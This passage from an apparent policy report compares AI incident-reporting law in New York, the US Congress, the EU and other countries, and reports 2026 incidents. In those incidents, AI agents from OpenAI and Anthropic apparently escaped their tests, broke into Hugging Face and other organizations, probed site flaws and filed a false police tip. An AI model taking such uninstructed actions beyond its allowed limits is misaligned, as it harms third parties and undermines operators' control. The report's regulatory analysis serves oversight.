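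According to National Law Review's summary, New York's large fines cover failures to publish required documents, report incidents or follow the company's own safety framework, as well as certain misleading statements. Failing to file a near-miss report doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories. Unless a court treated it as a failure to report an incident, DIGIT could end up using its power to require near-miss reports when nobody had the power to penalize companies for not filing them.

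Some changes are beyond DIGIT's authority. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Governor Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. A duty to build such a switch would probably need a new statute, because section 1429 deals with implementing the existing law and with reporting and publication.

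The same limit applies to several reforms that Matias and Zhang (2026) propose for New York in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that computing thresholds are a poor way to regulate AI agents, and that the state should judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly released model often cannot see what happens to it after release. DIGIT can make neither change by regulation, since the statute fixes the threshold and places its duties on developers. But DIGIT probably could write common standards for reporting incidents and analyzing them afterwards, without which Matias and Zhang warn that reports will be unreliable.

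New York has a procedure like California's for changes to the statute itself. Under section 1422 (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026), DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report from January 2028, including any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. These recommendations can concern any part of the law, including the definition of an incident.

Moran's bill delegates the most. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary consults developers and outside experts, then sets the capability thresholds that bring a model and its developer under the law. The Secretary can also shorten the reporting deadline and ask for further information in each report.

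The list of reportable activity ends with a catch-all for any other "capability, incident, or combination of circumstances" that the Secretary adds by rule-making, provided it relates to serious harm to national security or public safety. The Secretary might use it to require reports of near misses that a developer's own safeguards stopped, which the bill's near-miss clause leaves out. Developers would object that Congress had considered near misses and chosen a narrower rule. The Secretary would answer that the catch-all exists to cover what the rest of the list does not. This answer has a fair chance of succeeding because the catch-all expressly leaves the decision to the Secretary. However, a broad near-miss rule would also have to meet the bill's requirement that the Secretary avoid ambiguity and undue burden as far as practicable.

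The two states' power to designate federal standards could become important if Congress or a federal agency acts. Each state can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. General advice on handling incidents would not be enough. A developer that opts for the federal standard must declare its choice, and it then violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. A state regulation could therefore give legal force to federal guidance that otherwise has none.

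A federal law based on Moran's bill would fit California's rules more easily than New York's, because its seven-day reporting deadline is shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours. New York also requires developers that use a federal standard to send DIGIT copies of their federal reports when they file them, but the bill would stop DIGIT from using those copies to regulate the developer.

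### What New York has issued so far

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, 102 days before the law was due to apply. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company.

The state has since opened an online portal where large frontier developers register, and the Department of Financial Services has published guidance on how to comply. Neither National Law Review nor The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, mentions a proposed regulation. One possible reason is that the rule-making clause takes effect only on 1 January 2027. If DIGIT published a proposal that day and took as long to finalize it as its parent department took with its small-business lending rule, it would issue the final rule in mid-April 2028.

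| What New York has issued or requires | Does it bind? |
|---|---|
| Registration through the portal | Yes, from 1 January 2027, because the statute requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. Registering earlier is voluntary. |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027, under the statute. |
| Summaries of risks from internal use of models | Yes, from 1 January 2027. The statute requires them every three months, or on another schedule agreed with DIGIT. |
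| A filing date for those summaries, 30 days after each quarter ends | Not by itself. The date comes from guidance. |
| Additional incident reporting requirements | Nothing to bind yet. |

Section 1428, reproduced as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. That is about $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The ban on operating without a statement is potentially a much greater threat, but section 1428 does not specify how the state would enforce it. According to The Paypers, a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register.

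The same section requires a disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT therefore has some power to impose duties through the portal's form, without a separate regulation. The extent of this power is uncertain, because New York exempts forms and instructions from notice and comment only if they have no legal effect of their own. The form could safely ask for a company's address, but if it asked for a list of every near miss in the past year, a developer could plausibly argue that DIGIT had made a rule without following the rulemaking procedure.

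The 30-day filing date raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. A company that filed its summary on day 40 would miss the date in the guidance but might still meet the statute's requirement of a summary every three months. Most companies will presumably follow the date, since filing ten days sooner is easier than a dispute with their regulator. DIGIT could remove the doubt by putting the date into a regulation.

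### CIRCIA: four years without a final rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows how long it can take to settle the details of a reporting duty. President Biden signed it on 15 March 2022, after attacks on a fuel pipeline and other essential services had exposed how little the government knew about such incidents. The Act requires organizations in critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties fall on the organization under attack, so in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, CIRCIA would concern the hacked company and not the developer of the AI agents.

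The Act outlined its two central definitions but left CISA to decide which organizations are "covered entities" and which incidents are "covered cyber incidents". The reporting duties take effect only on the date CISA sets in its final rule. The Act gave CISA 24 months to publish a proposal and 18 months after that to issue the final rule.

CISA began in September 2022 with a request for information and a series of listening sessions. It published its proposal on 4 April 2024, about three weeks late. Comments were due by 3 June, but CISA extended the deadline to 3 July after companies asked for more time. The final rule was due by 4 October 2025. In September 2025, the government moved the date to May 2026, more than four years after the Act, in its published list of planned regulations. CISA said it needed the time to reduce the rule's burden and align it with other agencies' requirements.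 In February 2026 it announced a new round of public meetings about the proposal, and the reporting duty was still not in force.

The main dispute is over scope. CISA proposed to cover almost any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and some smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria. The sectors include food and agriculture, commercial facilities and information technology, so the proposal covered many companies whose services the country could do without for a week. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations and cost industry and government a combined $2.6 billion over 11 years. Industry groups and some members of Congress objected that this went well beyond what Congress intended, and that the definition of a substantial incident would include too many minor ones.

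CISA had a reasonable argument for covering many organizations. Attackers often enter an important network through a less important supplier, so an agency that hears only from the largest operators may miss the start of a campaign. But hundreds of thousands of covered organizations could send more reports than the agency's analysts can use.

The other complaint was duplication. A federal council reported in 2023 that 22 agencies already administered 45 separate requirements to report cyber incidents. CIRCIA exempts a company that gives substantially similar information to another agency within a similar time, but only if that agency has an agreement with CISA to share it. CISA cannot compel other agencies to enter these agreements. A new administration with a policy of cutting regulation also took office in January 2025, between the proposal and the deadline for the final rule.

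### The SEC: a similar rule in 16 months

The SEC proposed its cyber disclosure rule on 9 March 2022, six days before Biden signed CIRCIA. The comment period closed on 9 May. The commission reopened it that October because a technical fault might have lost some submissions. It adopted the final rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, and most companies had to report incidents from 18 December 2023.

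| | CIRCIA | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | New statute, March 2022 | Existing securities laws |
| Proposal | 4 April 2024 | 9 March 2022 |
| Final rule | Due 4 October 2025; missed | 26 July 2023 |
| Proposal to adoption | Unfinished after 22 months, in February 2026 | 504 days |
| Adoption to application | Not begun in February 2026 | 145 days for most companies |

Companies also contested the SEC's rule, arguing that early disclosure could help attackers who were still inside a network. In response, the commission narrowed what companies must describe and allowed a delay if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. It also dropped a proposed requirement to disclose which board members had cybersecurity expertise.

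The SEC finished sooner largely because it had less to decide. Its rule applies to public companies, which it already regulated and which already used the same form to report other important events. They must report a cyber incident if it is material, a standard the courts had already defined. The SEC had also published guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011 and 2018, so companies knew roughly what it expected. CISA had to define from scratch who must report and which incidents they must report, for industries as different as farming and nuclear power.

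The SEC's structure also helped. It is an independent commission, and in 2023 its rules did not need White House clearance. Three commissioners could adopt the rule over the objections of the other two. CISA is part of a larger department, and its rule has to pass through both that department and the White House. With only two cases, it's hard to say how much of the gap each factor explains. But the change of administration cannot explain all of it, because CISA took 751 days just to publish a proposal, all under the president who had signed the Act.

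Even the SEC's rule needed clarification once companies began to follow it. Some companies, anxious to comply, used the new section of the form for incidents they had not found to be material, which made it harder for investors to see which ones mattered. On 21 May 2024, 155 days after the rule began to apply, a senior SEC official issued a non-binding statement encouraging companies to report incidents not found to be material under a different heading.

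A regulation from DIGIT would resemble the SEC's in some respects. The office deals with a handful of companies that must register with it, and the statute already specifies which companies are covered and how soon they must report. The difficulty would be defining what triggers a report, because "materially increased catastrophic risk" has no case law comparable to that on materiality. The Secretary of Commerce's position would be closer to CISA's, because the Secretary would still have to choose the covered companies, but the deadline would be 180 days, compared with the 42 months Congress gave CISA.

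## How are incident rules made in the European Union and in other countries?

The European Union had a law on reporting frontier AI incidents more than a year before California did. The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the makers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act has only a few lines on which incidents these companies must report and when, and bodies with different powers supply the details.

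### Two duties to report

Two articles of the Act require providers to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, if the models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or the control of electricity supplies.

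One event can trigger both duties. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model and the tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the company may have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55.

| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
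| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened |
| Deadline in the Act | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" |
| Source of further detail | Code of Practice and a reporting template | Commission guidelines, in draft |
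| Applies from | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Member states set the rules |

Article 73 has little practical effect yet because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed the high-risk rules it depends on. The article's deadlines run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident. A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states.

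The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, so adoption took 1,149 days. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Article 55 applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching it. It therefore became binding only on 2 August 2026, 780 days after the signing. Models on the market before August 2025 also have a transitional period, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, so the obligations depend on the model as well as the company.

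### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

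This threshold is much lower than California's "catastrophic risk", since a single death or serious injury can be enough. It still excludes near misses, because one of the four harms must have occurred.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). On 30 May 2026, that page still had only the draft.

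The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets causation in the definition broadly. If a medical system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the harm. The guidance interprets other parts of the definition narrowly. Harm to property counts as serious only if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Commission would also limit the third category to large-scale infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights, even though Article 3(49) does not use the word "serious" there. It reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

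The draft also says that a business using a high-risk system should tell the provider within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. The provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under Article 73, providers that already have to report incidents under equivalent EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

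*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft guidelines assume one system and one cause. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. In such a case, each provider could say that its own system worked as intended. The Hugging Face break-in involved hundreds of agents, but it would be easier to handle because one company ran them all. The article also describes the guidelines as due to become binding in August 2026, which is inaccurate because guidelines only interpret the Act.

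More importantly for frontier developers, the draft does not cover Article 55. The Commission points out that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems. A model is a component of a system, so it is unclear how far the definition applies when a model causes harm before it is built into a product. For models, the draft refers readers to the Code of Practice and to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of general-purpose model providers' obligations. The Commission also promised a reporting template, which it published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A template sets out what to put in a report, but not how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* still described the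 law as not entirely clear on that point.

### The instruments that fill in the detail

EU law has several instruments for adding detail to a statute. They differ in who makes them and whether they bind companies.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Legal effect | What it can do about AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding; show how the Commission intends to apply the Act | Explain what "serious incident" means |
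| Code of practice | Independent experts, with companies and civil society, at the Commission's invitation | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance | Set deadlines and list what a report should contain |
| Implementing act | Commission, after a committee of member-state officials votes on the draft | Binding | Set common rules for applying Article 55, under limited conditions |
| Delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, extendable by three more | Binding | Change the computing threshold, and so who must report |
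| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; the law presumes that a company following it complies | Replace the Code as the usual way to show compliance with Article 55 |

A delegated act changes or supplements less essential parts of a statute, so Parliament and the Council can veto it. An implementing act makes sure member states apply a statute in the same way, so their officials vote on it. The Commission normally publishes a draft of either act and takes comments for four weeks.

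Under the Act as enacted in 2024, the Commission cannot use its delegated powers to rewrite the definition in Article 3(49). It can raise the threshold so that fewer developers have to report, but it cannot add near misses. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to raise the threshold. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

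The Act's implementing powers come closer to meeting the definition. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules for Article 55 itself. It judged the Code adequate on 1 August, so the condition was not met. The 2024 text also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, which is a stronger status than being judged adequate.

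Harmonised standards are slow to produce. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the standards supporting the high-risk rules. Until a standard for Article 55 is available, developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply with it.

### Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice

The Code took nine months to draft, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the date set in the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Commitment 9 of its safety chapter turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the time allowed for an initial report:

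| Incident | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The time for the initial report starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the developer's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The developer states what it does not yet know. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The analysis of root causes can come in these later reports. This staged approach resembles the one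 that Arnold and Llerena propose, and even the initial report must contain more than California's.

Signatories also promise to look for incidents by monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report problems, as the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes. This can shorten the time between an event and its discovery, but only if somebody outside the company notices the event, and nobody did in the case of the false police tip.

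The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines a near miss in the usual way, but developers do not have to report near misses separately. They include data on a near miss in a serious incident report if it seems connected to the incident. Regulators may therefore learn about warning signs only after the harm has occurred, which GovAI wants reporting laws to prevent.

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches raises a harder legal question, because Article 3(49) does not list such breaches among its four results. The deadline may apply only to breaches that also lead to one of those results. Alternatively, "serious incident" may have a wider meaning for models than for systems, in which case the break-in at Hugging Face clearly qualifies. The second reading makes the Code easier to apply, since a developer can recognize a cyberattack within five days but may need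 much longer to trace its consequences. However, a company that has not signed the Code could argue that a voluntary code cannot add a category of harm to the Act.

Signing the Code also does not guarantee compliance with the Act. According to the Code's stated objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, reproduced on an unofficial website). Conversely, a signatory that reports on day six has missed the Code's deadline, but the Commission could fine it only by showing that six days was an undue delay under the Act. The Code would be useful evidence of what the industry and the regulator considered reasonable.

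Signatories also agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data-breach notification, where a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The Code offers reporting companies less protection than Moran's bill would.

### What the Commission has done since the 2026 incidents

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before announcing it on 21 July, a day after tracing the attack to its own test. Anthropic also notified the Commission before disclosing its models' intrusions into three other organizations, as a Commission official confirmed in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. At a press conference on 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the cooperation with OpenAI as good, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración"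 con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI reported well within the Code's five-day deadline, although the Commission could not yet have fined it for being late.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, and it first used them on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests for information. One set asked makers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 says the requests to more than 30 companies concerned safety and security, but Mondaq's more detailed account suggests they were the copyright requests.

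Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail in October without naming the recipients. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the AI Office found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relays this report but notes that The Next Web had not verified it.

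A request for information is an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a large fine. By mid-October the Commission had not found any company in breach over the incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

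The AI Office has set up ways it could learn of incidents from people other than developers. Employees and contractors can report anonymously. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about the model's provider. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover breaches of Article 55, so a victim of an attack by AI agents may have no formal way to complain unless it also builds on the model, though it can still contact the Office informally.

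#### Incidents that OpenAI did not formally report

Two other episodes show how much the meaning of "serious" matters. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Researchers reported on 11 September that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

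A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the company did not report the German website either. This seems to conflict with ABC Color, which quotes Regnier confirming an incident report from OpenAI when asked about the website. But Regnier declined to say when the report had arrived, so he may have meant the earlier one about Hugging Face. Euractiv's account is more reliable because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents.

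The evidence does not show that the missing RubyGems report was a failure to follow EU rules, although Euractiv's headline presents it as one. If the agents tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the event was a near miss under the Code, and OpenAI did not have to report it separately. If they succeeded, it may have been a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days for reporting would then run from when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, which could be after the enforcement powers began. The German website is also a borderline case. Thousands of unwanted edits are probably not serious harm to property, but a successful attack on the site might be a serious breach.

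#### Does the Act cover tests?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, although this exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Lawyers have argued that the exemption covers the summer's incidents, all of which happened during tests. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official disagreed and said the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market.

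The official's argument fits the Act's purpose better than its wording. The Act uses "testing in real world conditions" for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, but OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach real websites. The Commission has a stronger argument in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI said that one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so testing it did not take place "before" its release. The other model was still unreleased, and the Commission would have a much weaker case if such a model had carried out the same attack alone. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, likewise concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

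The Code suggests wider coverage, because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised to report incidents that the Act may not require them to report. Only the EU's courts can settle how far the exemption extends.

### How NIS2 and DORA turned words into numbers

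Two EU cybersecurity laws began with definitions about as vague as the AI Act's, and both now have numerical thresholds. The NIS2 directive covers essential and important organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. They must report a "significant incident" with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to report "major" incidents involving their information technology.

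NIS2 instructed the Commission to specify, by 17 October 2024, when an incident is significant for certain digital businesses, such as cloud providers, data centres and online marketplaces. The Commission did so in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. An incident at any of these businesses is significant if it meets one of several general criteria, including:

- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower
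- a death or considerable damage to someone's health
- the theft of trade secrets
- a successful and apparently malicious intrusion that could cause severe operational disruption.

Further criteria depend on the type of service. For a cloud provider, an outage is significant if it is complete and lasts more than 30 minutes, or if it is partial, lasts over an hour and affects more than 5% of the provider's EU users or more than one million of them, whichever is fewer. Repeated smaller incidents can count as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months and together exceed the financial threshold. The AI Act has no similar rule for repeated incidents, though one would suit agents that cause many small problems in the same way.

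DORA instead classifies an incident as major if it affects critical services and also either involves a malicious intrusion that could cause data loss or meets at least two other thresholds. These include effects on more than 10% of the service's clients or on more than 100,000 clients, downtime of more than two hours for a critical service, and costs above €100,000. Requiring two thresholds means that companies don't have to report every short outage or moderately expensive repair.

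| | NIS2 thresholds | DORA thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 |
| Parent law signed | 14 December 2022 | 14 December 2022 |
| Draft published | 27 June 2024 | 19 June 2023 |
| Thresholds adopted | 17 October 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| Thresholds apply from | 7 November 2024 | 17 January 2025 |
| Parent law to adoption | 673 days | 455 days |
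| Draft to adoption | 112 days | 268 days |
| Adoption to application | 21 days | 310 days |

The Commission adopted the NIS2 thresholds on the last day allowed. It could draw on a 2018 regulation under the first NIS directive, whose thresholds included 100,000 affected users and €1 million in damage. That regulation was adopted 573 days after its parent law was signed, and the NIS2 thresholds came no faster despite the precedent. For DORA, the EU's three financial supervisors drafted the thresholds and had to deliver them by January 2024. NIS2 and DORA each set a deadline, named a drafter and included a power to make binding rules.

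Both reporting systems needed further legislation after the main EU law was adopted. NIS2 is a directive, which member states must turn into national law, and in November 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 23 of them for failing to do so fully. DORA applies directly, but the separate regulation that set its reporting times was published in the EU's official journal 34 days after DORA began to apply.

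The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable instruction to put numbers on "serious incident". The Commission could suggest figures in guidelines, as it did with the 5% test for property damage, but a developer could dispute them. Binding thresholds would probably require an amendment to the Act, and they would also be harder to write. A cloud outage can be measured well in users, hours and euros, but those measures do not capture why the Hugging Face break-in worried people, since it did little direct damage. A threshold for AI incidents might instead be based on the number of agents involved, the number of systems entered without permission, or how long a model operated outside its developer's control.

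### China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia

China regulates cyber incidents through administrative measures, which a ministry or agency issues under an existing statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on cybersecurity incident reporting in December 2023, under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. It issued the final version about 21 months later, in September 2025, effective 1 November 2025. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report a "relatively major" incident within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four. An annex sets numerical thresholds for each severity level. An incident is relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than one million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. An operator that took reasonable precautions and reported properly can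 receive a lighter penalty or none. As with CIRCIA in the United States, the organization whose network is affected must report, so the measures would not necessarily require anything of a developer whose agents attacked someone else.

South Korea combines a framework act with a presidential decree. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect 392 days later, on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of very large AI systems to assess and reduce risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. It does not set a deadline in hours or days for reporting an incident. The Act left the computing threshold to the decree, which set it at 10²⁶ operations and added other criteria. The ministry published the decree for comment in November 2025, and the government finished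 it just before the Act took effect. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring the order, but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI incidents, and its AI Security Institute tests models but has no regulations to enforce. Ministers can act quickly when they already have the power, as they did on cyber incidents. They made the Network and Information Systems Regulations on 19 April 2018 under a statute that let them implement EU law, and the regulations took effect 21 days later. Operators of essential services must report significant incidents within 72 hours, and sector regulators publish the numerical thresholds as guidance. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, would also require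 an initial notice within 24 hours and cover incidents that could have a significant impact but have not yet had one. It would extend the rules to data centres and let ministers add further services by regulation. Like the 2018 regulations, the bill is aimed at organizations that suffer cyber incidents.

In Australia, parliament passes a statute, and ministers then use rules to fill in details and bring duties into effect. Amendments to the country's critical infrastructure law, which received royal assent on 2 December 2021, require operators to report a cyber incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact on an essential service, and within 72 hours if the impact is less severe. The minister's rules brought this duty into effect in April 2022 with a three-month grace period, so companies had to comply from 8 July, 218 days after assent. The Cyber Security Act 2024 was faster. Parliament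 passed it within two months of its introduction, and from 30 May 2025 businesses with turnover above A$3 million had to report ransom payments within 72 hours. Ministers also set that turnover threshold by rule. The Act created a board to review major cyber incidents without assigning blame, which is similar to the independent investigation that GovAI recommends for AI.

The Australian government proposed mandatory safeguards for AI in September 2024, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing laws. If a foreign developer's agents broke into an Australian hospital's network, the hospital might therefore have to report the intrusion within 12 hours, but neither of these laws would require the developer to report it.

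## When does guidance or a voluntary promise become binding?

The US federal government, like Australia's, has relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. In autumn 2026 it issued a pledge, a demand and a set of recommended practices on AI incidents, none of which carried its own penalty. They could still gain legal force if a legislature, regulator or customer attached consequences to them.

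### The federal measures of autumn 2026

| Date | Measure | Addressed to | Legal power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | White House Accord | The six companies that signed | No enforcement mechanism |
| 9 October | Super Intelligence Force's statement on reporting | All AI companies | None named |
| 16 October | Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Organizations that train or test AI agents | None; voluntary |
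| 12 November | Discussion of legal protection for those who report | Critical infrastructure operators | None; options only |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the Accord | The same six companies | No enforcement mechanism |

The Accord is a single page. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to put a committee of independent directors in charge of the system. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

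None of the four layers of control requires a company to tell the government or a victim about an incident. The Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits of very different rigour. The signatories acknowledged that they were not making law, though Trump called the pact "morally binding". The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

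Ten days later, the Super Intelligence Force told companies that reporting was "not optional". Its full statement, printed in Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026), called reporting "a critical national security obligation" and told companies to "honor their obligations", but cited no statute. The statement mentioned the Accord, which it called a memorandum of understanding, but none of the Accord's four layers contains a reporting obligation.

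The Force's later actions also suggest that it had not yet made a rule. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, at a meeting that did not discuss new laws or rules. The Force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Two days after the meeting, the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). The Force's recommendations are due on 12 February 2027, 120 days after it adopted the charter.

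The October practices are much more precise. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set. Those limits may define the agent's task or protect human oversight, and they can be implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies therefore treat an agent's misbehavior as instructed if it happened because someone hid an instruction in a web page. An event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

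A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Together, these definitions cover far more than California's. The false police tip would probably count as a control incident even though Anthropic had not expressly barred its model from submitting forms, because the company had implicitly limited the model to its test. The activity behind OpenAI's alert of 27 June would probably count too.

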